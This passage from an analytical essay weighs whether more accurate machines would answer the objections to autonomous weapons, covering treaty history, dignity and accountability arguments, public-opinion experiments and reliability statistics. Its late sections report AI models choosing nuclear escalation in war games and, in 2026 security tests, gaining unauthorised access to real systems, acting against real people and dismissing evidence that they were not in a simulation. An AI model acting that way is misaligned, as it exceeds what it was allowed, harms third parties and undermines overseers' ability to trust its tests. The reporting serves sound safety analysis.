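| Blinding lasers, 1995 | Principled | Ban, defined by design purpose | Little so far | No known use in war by 2015 |
| Mines without timers, 1996 | Technical | Failure-rate limits for some mines | Better mines | In force, and mines that meet the standard are legal |
| All anti-personnel mines, 1997 | Mainly technical | Complete ban | Fear of Russia | Five withdrawals |
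| US cluster munitions, 2008 | Technical | 1% dud limit with a deadline | Late replacements and fear of war | The Pentagon dropped the deadline |
| Cluster munitions treaty, 2008 | Mainly technical | Ban with one narrow exception | Fear of Russia | One withdrawal |

Nine cases are too few for a statistical test, and people chose to study them because they already knew the outcomes. The cases also influenced one another. For example, the landmine treaty probably made the cluster munitions treaty possible. Some of the labels are debatable too, and another researcher could reasonably call the landmine ban principled, since campaigners had moral as well as technical objections.

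The most serious problem is that the stated reason for a ban is correlated with the weapon's military value. The principled bans that lasted cover gas and blinding lasers, which most armies could do without. Mines, bombers and cluster munitions were more useful, and the main objections to them were technical. Separating the two explanations would require principled bans on very useful weapons and technical bans on nearly useless ones. The table has no technical bans on nearly useless weapons. The crossbow and submarine limits were principled and covered useful weapons, and both failed. But a medieval church decree and a rule that submarine crews could hardly follow are weak evidence of how a modern treaty would fare.

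The landmine and cluster munitions treaties rested largely on technical grounds, but no member has left either by arguing that the weapons had improved. This is partly because neither treaty sets a failure rate that a better weapon could meet. The membership is also selective, since the United States, which would have been the member most likely to leave over better mines, never joined the landmine treaty.

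Making a ban categorical gave much less protection against a changed threat, as the withdrawals over Russia showed. No state has left the gas or laser bans, but no government that felt threatened has seen either weapon as the best way to defend its border. The record of these two bans is therefore not evidence of whether a principled reason would keep such a government in a treaty.

The history of the landmine treaty is better evidence than a comparison between weapons, because the treaty's stated reason and form stayed the same while governments' behaviour changed. In 2022 Scharre and Lamberth rated it "generally successful", but they noted that Finland and Ukraine had suggested in 2014, the year Russia annexed Crimea, that they might withdraw. The growing threat from Russia explains the timing of the later withdrawals, which the treaty's original reasons cannot explain. A ban with a stronger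 moral basis might still have lost fewer members under the same threat.

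## Would more accurate machines remove the objections to autonomous weapons?

No treaty yet specifically limits autonomous weapons, so supporters of such a treaty can still choose which objection to base it on. Their most common objection is that machines would kill civilians by mistake, which is also the one that better engineering could remove.

### Mistakes about civilians

In 2019 Rosert and Sauer found that all the major supporters of a ban put the danger to civilians first. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental groups, warned of "tragic mistakes" by machines that lack human judgment. Campaigners had good reason to emphasise this, because the same argument had already worked in the campaigns against landmines and cluster munitions.

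Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech, gave the main reply in *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009), where he argued that robots could eventually obey the law of war better than soldiers do. A robot doesn't have to protect itself, so it can hold its fire when a target is uncertain, where a frightened soldier might shoot. It can combine readings from many sensors faster than a person can, and it won't act out of revenge for a dead friend. Arkin often cited a 2006 US Army survey of troops in Iraq, in which about one in ten admitted to mistreating non-combatants and fewer than half agreed that non-combatants deserved dignity and respect.

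Arkin also sketched a design in which a program he called an "ethical governor" would sit between the robot's targeting software and its weapon. It would check each proposed attack against prohibitions drawn from the law of war and the mission's orders, and block any attack that broke one. It would then look for the weapon and aiming point that endangered the fewest civilians, and block the attack if the expected harm was still out of proportion. The hardest step is recognising civilians, which the robot must do before the governor can protect them.

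Arkin did not think such robots were ready. He supported a moratorium until they were, which is a reliability-based limit with human performance as the benchmark.

### Why Rosert and Sauer put dignity first

Rosert and Sauer agreed with this objection but gave two reasons for not building the case for a ban on it. The first, a strategic one, was that the objection might stop applying if machines became more accurate, and it already drew campaigners into arguments about technology that nobody had built. The second was that it could lead to a weaker rule than a ban. If the only problem is the danger to civilians, governments can offer to restrict the weapons to places where few civilians are likely to be, such as the high seas or a designated "kill box".

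Rosert and Sauer also had a moral reason for not basing the ban on the killing of civilians. That argument implies that nothing is wrong with using a machine that kills only soldiers. They rejected this implication because soldiers have dignity too. They wanted to base the ban on the principle that only humans should make life-and-death decisions on the battlefield, whoever the target is and however accurately a machine could pick it.

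The strategic reason is a prediction about which argument will keep persuading people, and it does not show that the dignity argument is correct. Someone who sees nothing special in death by machine could accept the prediction and still conclude that autonomous weapons will one day be acceptable. Diplomats had also shown little interest in dignity. In 2018, a group of CCW experts published ten possible guiding principles, of which five were legal and none mentioned dignity.

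### What dignity is supposed to rule out

Christof Heyns, a South African lawyer who was then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, raised the dignity objection in a 2013 report to the Human Rights Council. He wrote that machines "lack morality and mortality" and so should not have the power of life and death over people. He later added that a person facing a machine cannot make even a futile appeal to the attacker's humanity. Rosert and Sauer similarly object that the machine reduces its victim to a data point. They cite the German constitution, which protects dignity and forbids treating people as mere objects.

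The philosopher Peter Asaro thought that a killing can be just only if someone has weighed the reasons for it, and that a machine's output cannot replace that judgment. Shany and Shereshevsky (2025), in *Programmed to Obey*, quote his conclusion: "Justice itself cannot be delegated to automated processes."

These arguments would still apply to more accurate machines, because a drone that never mistook a farmer for a soldier would still not understand what it was doing to the soldier. Critics therefore dispute the arguments themselves.

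Critics often complain that dignity is vague. Kahn, in *Lethal autonomous weapon systems and respect for human dignity*, lists several major obstacles to banning the weapons on this ground, starting with the concept itself. Rosert and Sauer reply that the law of war already relies on vague ideas, including proportionality and unnecessary suffering. That is true, but lawyers have spent decades giving those terms content through cases and military manuals, and nobody has yet done the same for dignity in targeting.

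Critics also say that a dead person is equally dead whether a human or a machine killed them. Rosert and Sauer answer that the difference matters to the victim, and even more to the society that does the killing. At present, some soldiers have to live with having killed. A society that spares everyone this burden may, they think, lose touch with basic humanitarian norms. The claim about society is a forecast, so evidence could count for or against it.

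Existing military practices pose a harder challenge to the dignity objection. The law professor Kevin Jon Heller pointed to "reconnaissance by fire", in which soldiers shoot into a place where enemies may be hiding without knowing who, if anyone, is there. He also cited the CAPTOR, a naval mine that releases a torpedo when it detects a submarine. If these practices do not violate dignity, it is unclear why a drone with better sensors would.

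Schwarz and Renic, in *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason*, reply that a soldier who fires blindly into a treeline still understands what it means to kill a person and can take responsibility for it. This reply works less well for mines, since nobody decides anything when a mine goes off. Schwarz and Renic distinguish AI systems from such weapons by arguing that AI systems choose among a much broader range of targets, with much more autonomy. But this is a difference of degree, which is an awkward basis for an absolute rule. Someone who objects to autonomous weapons on grounds of dignity could instead accept that some of the older weapons are wrong too.

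### The freedom not to shoot

Shany and Shereshevsky see a further problem with the dignity arguments. People wrote the drone's software and decided where to send it, so it is not obvious how their decision differs from that of a soldier who fires a rifle. Shany and Shereshevsky look to the soldier's ability to refuse as a possible difference.

The law of war generally permits soldiers to kill enemy combatants but does not require them to. George Orwell, who fought in the Spanish Civil War, described seeing an enemy soldier run along the top of a trench, half-dressed and holding up his trousers. Orwell could lawfully have shot him but didn't, partly because a man holding up his trousers looked like a "fellow-creature" rather than a "Fascist". A drone programmed to attack enemy soldiers would have fired without breaking the law.

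Shany and Shereshevsky assume for the sake of argument that machines can follow the law better than people. They object that such machines would systematically use force to the full extent the law allows. This objection becomes stronger as the technology improves, because a more accurate weapon misses fewer of the people it may lawfully kill.

Shany and Shereshevsky value the possibility that a soldier will refuse for a reason nobody foresaw. Engineers could not restore that possibility by programming a drone with a list of exceptions, such as sparing anyone who is bathing or half-dressed, because they would have to write the list in advance. The obvious objection is that the freedom to choose also allows soldiers to commit massacres. Shany and Shereshevsky acknowledge that emotions such as anger and cruelty can lead soldiers to break the law, so they defend choice itself and do not claim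 that soldiers usually choose well. Statistics showing that soldiers often choose badly would therefore not refute their argument, but the argument is also hard to weigh against lives. If human control led to a hundred more civilian deaths, they would have to explain why the freedom to refuse was worth that many.

The philosophers Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser made two arguments against autonomous weapons in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons* (2015). The first was that nobody can reduce moral judgment to rules a computer could follow. Progress in machine learning has weakened that argument, since engineers no longer need to write down every rule. The second concerns motives and does not depend on how well the machine performs. They imagined a racist who joins a just war because he wants to kill people of the enemy's ethnicity, but who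 kills only lawful targets. Most people would think there was something wrong with sending him, although he makes no mistakes. A machine does not hate anyone, but like the racist, it does not act for good moral reasons.

One reply is that the relevant reasons belong to the commander who sends the machine, as they do when a commander fires a missile. Armies also accept conscripts who fight only because they fear punishment. And even if acting for the right reasons matters, it may be only one consideration, which saving enough lives could outweigh.

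### Who would answer for the mistakes that remain?

Robert Sparrow, an Australian philosopher, argued in *Killer Robots* (2007) that a war can be just only if someone is responsible for the deaths in it. He imagined an autonomous weapon that commits what would be a war crime if a soldier did it, and asked who could be blamed. The programmers may have warned the army that the system would make choices they could not predict. The commander ordered its use but did not choose the target and could not control the choice. Punishing the machine would be pointless because it cannot suffer. Sparrow concluded that it would be unfair to blame anyone, so armies should not use such weapons.

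Many critics think he was too quick to excuse the commander. Wood (2024), in *Reply to Collective Responsibility and Artificial Intelligence*, argues that in almost every case one or more people are obviously responsible for the decision to deploy the weapon and for its consequences. A commander who releases an unpredictable weapon near a village has risked other people's lives, and a court could punish that recklessness.

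Bo (2025), in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, also denies that the accountability gap is inevitable, but she thinks the law would have to change to close it. The law of war crimes mainly targets intended harm, while errors with AI often come from several small failures by different people and machines. She adds that a court may blame the wrong person. In some aviation cases, responsibility stayed with the pilot even as automated systems took over more of the flying.

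More accurate machines would cause fewer wrongful deaths, but whether that shrinks the accountability gap depends on how one measures it. Suppose soldiers wrongly kill 100 civilians and nobody is accountable for 90 of those deaths, while machines doing the same job wrongly kill 40 and nobody is accountable for any of them. The number of deaths for which nobody is accountable falls from 90 to 40, but the share rises from 90% to 100%. Heller would prefer the machines, because he thinks their accountability gap matters only if it is larger than the one soldiers already create. For example, a soldier who destroys a civilian vehicle because he sincerely believes it is a tank commits no war crime. Sparrow thinks it is wrong in itself to use a weapon when nobody can be held responsible for its killings, so a lower total would not remove his objection.

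### The dispute over Heller's article

In *The Concept of “The Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, Heller (2023) mainly argued that critics of autonomous weapons seem to have in mind a soldier who does not exist, one who sees accurately, reasons well and is unaffected by anger or fear. Psychological research shows that bias, emotion and fatigue badly distort human decisions, especially in combat. Heller thought it only a matter of time before machines complied with the law better than soldiers. In 2025 the Harvard National Security Journal published two replies, along with his response.

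Schwarz and Renic challenged the evidence. Heller had cited an accuracy of 94.78% in recognising objects, which came from a company's own material. A figure of nearly 95% for detecting guns came from a promotional video for a product meant for places such as shopping malls and hotels. Neither figure is good evidence of accuracy on a battlefield, where soldiers hide and the weather interferes with cameras. Schwarz and Renic wanted people to judge military AI by how armies use it, and cited an account of Project Maven, an American targeting programme, in which a person could approve as many as 80 targets in an hour. They called it "an article of faith" that autonomous weapons would one day behave better than soldiers.

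Bo questioned the comparison between humans and machines. Most armies plan to combine the two, so an error often has both human and mechanical causes. She quoted a +972 Magazine report on Lavender, an Israeli system that marks people as suspected militants. One source said he usually spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, only to make sure the target was male. In such a case it makes little sense to ask whether the human or the machine is more accurate. Few statistics exist on how often human targeteers make mistakes, so the benchmark is uncertain too.

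Replying in *The Fetishization of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, Heller agreed that companies exaggerate and that nobody knows how good the machines will become. But he had never proposed a fixed standard. In his view, an army may use an autonomous weapon in a particular situation only if the weapon would comply with the law at least as well as soldiers would there, and the state that wants to use it must show this. He expects machines to meet that condition fairly soon in the air and at sea, but in dense cities it may take decades or never happen. He says he will happily join the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots if machines never outperform soldiers.

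Heller thinks that in combined systems, people should stay involved where the machine is untrustworthy and step aside where it is trustworthy, because they can ruin a good recommendation by ignoring it. He also thinks much of the law of war is simpler than his critics suppose. It usually depends on visible things, such as a uniform, raised hands or a white flag, and machines may come to recognise these well. He accepts that some cases need human judgment, such as two boys playing with toy guns. The Red Cross's example of a soldier who is laying down a rifle but looks ready to fire it suggests there may be many more such cases.

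Heller asked his critics whether they would still reject autonomous weapons that killed fewer civilians than soldiers do, and much of the disagreement depends on the answer. A critic who would accept such weapons has a reliability-based objection, even if it is put in moral language, while one who would still reject them has to explain why the extra civilian deaths from using soldiers are acceptable. Heller complained that his critics did not make clear which position they held. Schwarz and Renic come closest to the second when they call the machines "intrinsically evil as instruments of killing", but they spend much of their reply arguing that the machines will not perform well. These two objections are consistent, but only the claim of intrinsic evil would still apply if the machines turned out to work.

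Heller judges weapons by their consequences, but that does not rule out a ban without exceptions. His comparison of the harm a machine or a soldier would do in a particular fight also takes the war as given, but having the machines might change how many fights there are.

### Objections to weapons that work well

A government that can fight without risking its own soldiers may go to war more readily. Rosert and Sauer note that modern warfare already shields the public from many of its political and financial burdens, particularly in democracies. Autonomous weapons could shield it further. If they halved civilian deaths in each war but made wars three times as frequent, total civilian deaths would rise by half.

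Those figures are only an illustration, and nobody knows how large the effect would be. But the objection does not depend on the machines making errors. A government is more likely to trust a weapon that works, so accuracy probably makes this problem worse. Critics of this objection can fairly point out that body armour, cruise missiles and remotely piloted drones also protect soldiers, and few people want to ban them for that reason.

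More reliable machines would only partly reduce the risk of escalation. Better sensors would help if a defensive system mistook a flock of birds for missiles and fired. They would help much less if two opposing systems identified each other's movements correctly and responded as programmed, before anyone could telephone the other side. The danger would then come from the systems' speed and programming. Slower response times or a human pause before retaliation might reduce it, though an army that expects its enemy to react instantly will be reluctant to accept either.

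Autonomous weapons could also concentrate power. Rulers have always needed other people to carry out their violence, and those people sometimes refuse. During the August 1991 coup attempt in Moscow, the KGB's elite Alpha unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed. A leader with enough obedient machines would not need soldiers' consent. The freedom that Shany and Shereshevsky want to preserve for the enemy soldier's sake therefore also protects citizens from their own government.

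Here, too, a more capable weapon is more dangerous. A machine that can pick out the organisers of a protest is a better tool of repression than one that confuses protesters with bystanders. The objection has limits, since dictators have often found troops willing to shoot, and machines still need people to build, supply and repair them. It also applies mainly to domestic repression, which a treaty on the conduct of war between states might not cover.

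### Does public opposition depend on errors?

Campaigners often cite public opinion, partly because the Martens Clause, a provision in the law of war, appeals to the "dictates of public conscience". Some lawyers think widespread revulsion could help make a weapon illegal. An Ipsos poll in 26 countries in December 2018, commissioned by the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, found 61% opposed to lethal autonomous weapons and 22% in favour, according to Human Rights Watch's *Poll Shows Strong Opposition to Killer Robots* (2019). But such a poll doesn't show whether more accurate weapons would change people's minds.

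Horowitz (2016), in *Public opinion and the politics of the killer robots debate*, tested this with a survey experiment. The political scientist Charli Carpenter had found in 2013 that about 55% of Americans opposed autonomous weapons. Horowitz asked a convenience sample of Americans a similar question, but gave some of them more context. For example, he told some that the weapons were more effective than the alternatives and others that they were not, and some versions mentioned protecting American troops. People who received no context were mostly opposed, as in Carpenter's survey, but support rose significantly when the weapons appeared more useful.

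Carpenter argued in *How Not to Measure the Public Conscience* (Duck of Minerva, 2016) that Horowitz had tested only conditions favourable to the weapons, and that researchers who want to know the public's conscience should not prime people at all. Horowitz replied in *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons* (2016) that he had not claimed to measure conscience. He said he wanted to know how firm the opposition was, and that people already opposed the weapons without prompting. The experiment does show that opposition can shift, but military usefulness is not the same as accuracy, so the experiment does not show how much errors matter.

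In *Algorithmic Aversion*, Ondřej Rosendorf and colleagues tested how the risk of error affects people's preference between remotely piloted and autonomous drones. In June 2022 they asked 999 American adults to imagine a UN-mandated operation against the militant group Boko Haram in Nigeria. A commander wanted to strike a suspected training camp in a village and could send either a drone with a remote human pilot or one that chose its own target. The researchers randomly varied what they told participants about the risk of mistaking civilians for insurgents, then asked which drone they would prefer.

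They reported the results as odds ratios. The odds are the number of people who chose the autonomous drone divided by the number who chose the piloted one, and the ratio compares the odds between groups. The last column below converts the ratios into approximate percentages, starting from the 7% in the first group.

| What participants learned about the autonomous drone | Odds compared with the row above | Approximate share choosing it |
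|---|---|---|
| Nothing about its risk | – | 7% |
| Same risk as the piloted drone | 2.0 times | 13% |
| Somewhat lower risk | 10.2 times | 61% |
| Much lower risk | 1.2 times (not statistically significant) | 66% |

When the risks were equal, most people still wanted a human pilot, so fear of errors cannot be their only reason. But a majority chose the autonomous drone when it was modestly more accurate. Many participants seem to have treated human control as a tie-breaker, which they would give up to protect civilians. A sizeable minority preferred the piloted drone even when it was much more likely to hit the wrong people, and their objection looks closer to categorical.

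Without such information, people tended to assume that the machine was worse. A separate sample of 300 people estimated the risk of misidentification, on average, at about 55% for the autonomous drone and 37% for the piloted one. That helps explain why only 7% chose the autonomous drone at first.

The experiment found less support for the objections about responsibility and dignity. Telling people that officers would be accountable for unlawful deaths did not significantly change their choice. In another survey of 1,037 people, 57% thought it was harder to hold anyone legally accountable for deaths caused by an autonomous drone, but this belief did not predict which drone they preferred. A month after the main experiment, 836 of its participants answered questions about dignity, including one about a machine that carries out executions. Rosendorf and colleagues found only limited evidence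 that people who cared more about dignity were more opposed to autonomous drones.

These results probably overstate how easily an army could win people over. Participants had to choose one of the two drones, and they were given the error rates. In real life a defence ministry would announce the figures, and people might not believe them. But opponents may also overstate their principles when a pollster offers them a list of reasons. In a 2020 Ipsos survey, about 66% of opponents agreed that letting machines decide to kill would "cross a moral line".

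Jungherr and colleagues measured such principles separately in their nine-country survey. They standardised the results, so an effect of 1 would mean, roughly, that two attitudes rose together in exact proportion, and 0 would mean no relationship.

Across all six military uses of AI in the survey, principled opposition had an effect of −0.02, which is close to zero. For fully autonomous lethal force alone, the effect was −0.17. General optimism about AI had a much larger effect in the opposite direction, at 0.74. If people become more optimistic about AI as it improves in ordinary life, support for autonomous weapons could grow even if no one's moral views change. However, the survey measured attitudes at only one time, so it cannot show that one attitude causes another. It also had no question about how people would respond to a machine that made fewer mistakes.

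On a scale from 1 to 7, average support for fully autonomous lethal force, the least popular use, fell below the midpoint only in Britain, where it was 3.89. The 2018 poll found 61% opposition, but it used a different question. Jungherr and colleagues described a defence system that destroys enemy units on the battlefield, and they expect that a question about an offensive weapon would have revealed more principled opposition.

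## How would anyone show that a military AI system is reliable enough?

In Rosendorf's survey experiment, the researchers told participants how likely each drone was to hit the wrong people. An army that wanted to end a reliability-based limit would first have to measure that risk. It would also have to specify the task, the environment, the comparator (the people or weapons that would otherwise do the job) and the tolerated failure rate, because "reliable enough" has no definite meaning without them.

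A drone may recognise tanks well in a desert at noon and badly in a snowy forest, so its failure rate depends on the conditions. One wrong identification in 100 might be acceptable if the drone only photographs vehicles for an analyst, but not if it attacks them. Wood and colleagues point out that whether the use of a military system is permissible usually depends far more on the context and the limits on its use than on the system itself. Testing also cannot determine how many mistakes are too many, so somebody has to decide that.

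### What average accuracy leaves out

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) uses ideas from aviation and nuclear engineering to measure the reliability of AI agents, meaning language models that take actions such as searching the web or changing a database. It divides reliability into four components. The examples in the last column apply them to a targeting drone.

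| Component | What it measures | How a drone could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether the same task gives the same result each time | It identifies a lorry correctly on one pass and as a rocket launcher on the next |
| Robustness | Whether performance holds up when conditions change | Dust on the lens doubles its errors |
| Predictability | Whether its stated confidence shows when it is likely to be wrong | It reports 99% confidence in a wrong identification |
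| Severity | How much harm its failures do | It hits a bus, when it could have merely missed a tank |

Average accuracy does not show whether a system's errors are predictable. Suppose two drones are each wrong in 1% of attacks. One fails only in fog, so its commander can prevent the errors by keeping it on the ground in fog. The other fails at random, so the commander can prevent its errors only by no longer using it.

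These measures can be demanding. For example, an agent that succeeds in a share *s* of its attempts at a task gets a consistency score of (2*s* − 1)². Five successes out of five score 1, but four out of five score only 0.36. Five failures also score 1, so the measure is useful only alongside accuracy. Rabanser and colleagues kept severity out of their overall score because an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1% would still have a good average. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) likewise describes agent failures in general as mostly benign, with a few catastrophic.

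Rabanser and colleagues then ran 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on web research and simulated customer service, with five attempts at each task. Accuracy rose substantially over that period, but overall reliability improved only a little. Models often failed to repeat a success. They handled software faults that the researchers introduced well, but many performed worse when the instructions were reworded. Newer models broke fewer rules, and their stated confidence was closer to their actual success rate.

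Handling airline bookings is very different from fighting a war. Rabanser and colleagues also left out deliberate attacks on the agents, and a military system has to work against people who are trying to make it fail.

### How many trials it takes

Suppose an army must show that a system fails less than once in 1,000 uses, the figure the 1996 mine protocol sets for mines still live after 120 days. The army runs *n* trials and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of that result is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* at which that chance drops to 5%. For reasonably large *n*, the bound is about 3/*n*.

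| Trials without a failure | Highest failure rate still plausible |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 12 | 22% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Showing a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 therefore takes about 3,000 trials without a failure. A single failure raises the requirement to about 4,700. Weapons programmes often run far fewer trials. The American guided rocket that replaced a cluster munition had 12 test missions for effectiveness, and even 12 successes would have been compatible with a failure rate of one in five.

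Some industries demand much lower error rates. American aviation regulators aim for no more than one catastrophic error per billion flight hours, according to Rabanser and colleagues. Showing that by trials alone would take three billion hours without a catastrophe, so engineers also analyse an aircraft's parts and model how each could fail. That approach works less well for a neural network, because engineers usually can't work out its behaviour by examining its parts. Software updates also require more testing, since nobody can assume that the results of 3,000 trials of the old version apply to the new one.

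### Why a 99% accurate classifier can be wrong half the time

A classifier is software that sorts things into categories, here combatants and civilians. Its sensitivity is the share of combatants it flags as combatants, and its specificity is the share of civilians it does not flag. Suppose both are 99%, and an army uses the classifier in a town of 10,000 people where one person in 100 is a combatant.

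The town has 100 combatants, and the classifier flags 99 of them. It also has 9,900 civilians, and the classifier wrongly flags 1% of them, which is another 99 people. Only half of the 198 people it flags are combatants. In general, if *b* is the share of combatants in the population, the share of flags that are right is:

sensitivity × *b* ÷ [sensitivity × *b* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *b*)]

| Sensitivity | Specificity | Combatants in the population | Share of flags that are right |
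|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 95% | 1 in 100 | 16% |
| 99% | 99% | 1 in 100 | 50% |
| 99% | 99.9% | 1 in 100 | 91% |
| 99% | 99.9% | 1 in 1,000 | 50% |
| 99% | 99% | 1 in 2 | 99% |

Cutting false alarms by a factor of ten raises the share of correct flags to 91%, but the gain disappears if the army moves the system to a place where combatants are ten times rarer. On a front line where half the people are soldiers, 99% of flags are correct even without that cut. A rule requiring "99% accuracy" would permit the systems in every row but the first, although in two of those rows only about half the flags are correct. Systems with the accuracy of about 95% that Heller cited would do even worse in a town like this one.

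A person who checks each flag can remove many of the classifier's errors, but only by using information it lacked. Someone who glances at the same blurred image will tend to make the same mistake.

### Why battlefield failures are not independent

The figure of 3,000 trials depends on each trial being independent and on wartime conditions matching those in the test. Suppose an army flies 300 trials at each of ten test ranges. If terrain determines whether the system fails, the army has only ten independent results. Even if the system never fails at those ranges, it could still fail in a quarter of the places it might go.

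An enemy makes this worse by looking for the conditions in which the system fails. Random trials might include a rare camouflage pattern once or never, but an enemy who discovers that it defeats the software can paint it on every vehicle. Conditions can also change quickly, as they have in Ukraine. Russian jamming cut the radio links to Ukrainian attack drones, so some Ukrainian weapons now continue to the target by themselves if they lose the link in the last kilometre. Russia can respond with decoys or another countermeasure, and trials held before the countermeasure existed could not measure how well the weapon will cope with it.

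Copies of the same software also share the same faults. Suppose 1,000 drones each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of attacking the wrong target on a given day. If their errors are independent, the army can expect about one wrongful strike a day. If a single fault affects every drone at once, all 1,000 attack the wrong targets on one day in 1,000, and none do on the other days. The average is the same, but in the second case the army would probably see no wrongful strikes until the day every drone failed. Soldiers also share biases and bad orders, but they rarely all make the same mistake at the same moment.

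Shared errors also weaken back-up systems. If two sensors each mistake 1% of civilians for combatants and their errors are unrelated, both will be wrong about only one civilian in 10,000. But if both mistake shovels for rifles, the second sensor adds almost no protection.

### What armies and companies have disclosed

Public measurements of real military systems are scarce, and most come from people with a commercial interest. Shield AI, an American company, makes software that helps munitions find their targets. Its president told Aviation Week that munitions using the software hit their targets at least 75% of the time in real conflicts (*Autonomy Software Key To Restoring Precision To Munitions*). That may be a great improvement under heavy jamming. But a hit rate doesn't separate harmless misses from strikes on the wrong thing, and the rate of those strikes matters most for civilians.

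Amir (2026) reported in *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* that in September 2026 a Swedish drone with NATO backing chose a target and bombed it, using a map that a person had drawn. The demonstration shows that the drone can do this, but a single success provides almost no information about how often it would fail. The map had also partly determined where the drone could attack.

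Even less is known about software that identifies people. The facial recognition company Clearview AI says it has collected two billion images from Russian social media, and it has offered its services to Ukraine. Wood and colleagues found the overall reliability of Clearview's software unclear.

Older autonomous weapons have a longer record. In *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, Schneider interviewed Michael Horowitz, who ran the 2016 survey experiment and later oversaw the Pentagon office that rewrote Directive 3000.09. Horowitz says about 40 militaries have used autonomous weapons since the 1980s, mostly defensive guns such as the Phalanx that follow fixed rules. He also describes a newer kind, a munition with an image classifier trained on a very specific target, such as Russian tanks.

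Engineers can test a weapon like that on a defined task by showing it thousands of tanks, tractors and buses in varied weather and counting its mistakes. The results might not hold on new terrain or against enemy tricks, but they would at least measure how well the weapon does that task. A general language model accepts almost any instruction, and there is no complete list of situations to test it in. Horowitz thinks language models are not ready to run autonomous weapons, and Anthropic has said the same of its own models. Horowitz adds that it is hard even to work out how the military should test language models for this use.

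### Language models in war games

Nobody has published a test of a language model commanding real weapons, but researchers have tested many models in simulated crises. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) gave eight models 151 scenarios written by experts and asked what a government should do. In the scenarios about escalation, the models chose among five options ranging from no escalation to nuclear use. The researchers asked every question five times and shuffled the options each time.

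All five answers matched on only 43% of the escalation questions. The share of answers that recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models. Most of these were threats. Gemini recommended nuclear use most often, in 1.9% of its answers, but it was also the most likely to recommend no escalation. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea.

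These questions have no correct answers, so the benchmark measures consistency, not accuracy. Different advice for different countries may also be sensible. The researchers used a setting that leaves some randomness in each answer, which an army could reduce. That might not make the answers consistent, since Rabanser and colleagues set the randomness to zero wherever a model allowed it and still found poor consistency. The language of the question may also matter. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), some models recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English.

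In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Depending on the model, they used tactical nuclear weapons in 64% to 86% of their games, and none ever made a concession. GPT-5.2 used these weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in every game with one. A tester who had watched only the games without a deadline would have called it restrained. Its opponents made the same mistake. In two games, GPT-5.2 launched a massive nuclear attack just after Gemini predicted that it would hold back.

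The games with deadlines also had different storylines, so the deadline may not explain the whole change. A model may also behave differently when advising a government than when playing to win a game. But an army could not assume that the model would behave better as an adviser, and would have to test it under realistic pressure to find out.

### When models in security tests acted on real systems

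In 2026, several models did affect the real world during tests. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems while attempting computer security exercises. The models' instructions said they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected.

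The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, had a similar problem in July after deliberately giving models internet access. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) attributes nine of these to Claude Mythos 5, in 43 runs. The average failure rate of 8% therefore describes no model in the test well, because Mythos 5 took such action in 21% of its runs and the other models did so in one of 79, or about 1%.

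The models in these incidents failed by going beyond the limits of their tasks, not because they lacked ability. In Anthropic's four cases, they worked for between 10 and 34 hours at a stretch and got into real systems by themselves. General models can now carry out long, difficult operations without human help, and greater skill makes it more dangerous when they exceed their limits. A reliability threshold that counted only unfinished tasks might have recorded some of these runs as successes.

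The incidents also show how much a failure rate depends on which situations are counted. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts of its models' work and found no other case as serious, which makes such incidents look rarer than one in 100 million. But when Anthropic recreated the conditions of one incident, Mythos 5 took severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic had not detected misalignment this severe before release because it had never tested that combination of circumstances.

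Mythos 5 repeatedly reasoned that it was in a simulation, despite considerable evidence that it was not. Clearer evidence had little effect on its actions until the proof was unambiguous. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, found that it frequently attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. They found similar results in other companies' models. So a tester cannot rely on a model's own account of what it would do, and a model that thinks a test is unreal may act differently in a war. A tank classifier's test results are easier to interpret because it has no beliefs about whether it is being tested.

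These were tests with the usual safeguards switched off, and Anthropic found that its newer monitoring would have blocked the behaviour. The models never pursued goals beyond the exercise. Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is telling Claude to conduct a cyberattack. This assessment is less comforting for military use, since an armed force might give that instruction. AISI (2026) argues in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* that the problem matters beyond testing because people increasingly give models long tasks without supervision.

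Narrow software may already be reliable enough to attack radars or incoming missiles in places with few civilians, though outsiders have little data to check this. Nobody has shown that it can tell fighters from civilians in a crowded town. General language models are far more capable than they were two years ago, but the public tests give no good reason to trust them to choose targets unsupervised.

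### Is human error the right benchmark?

The best argument for a human benchmark is that soldiers will carry out the attacks if the machine doesn't. Suppose soldiers wrongly kill civilians in 2% of attacks and a machine would do so in 1%. A fixed threshold of 0.1% would rule out the machine and leave the attacks to soldiers, who would wrongly kill civilians in ten more of every 1,000 attacks. Horowitz applies this reasoning to weapons in general. He would call an autonomous weapon ready when it is at least as good as existing weapons, and he finds the ethical objections unpersuasive if it hits its target more reliably than a tired 18-year-old and a human remains accountable.

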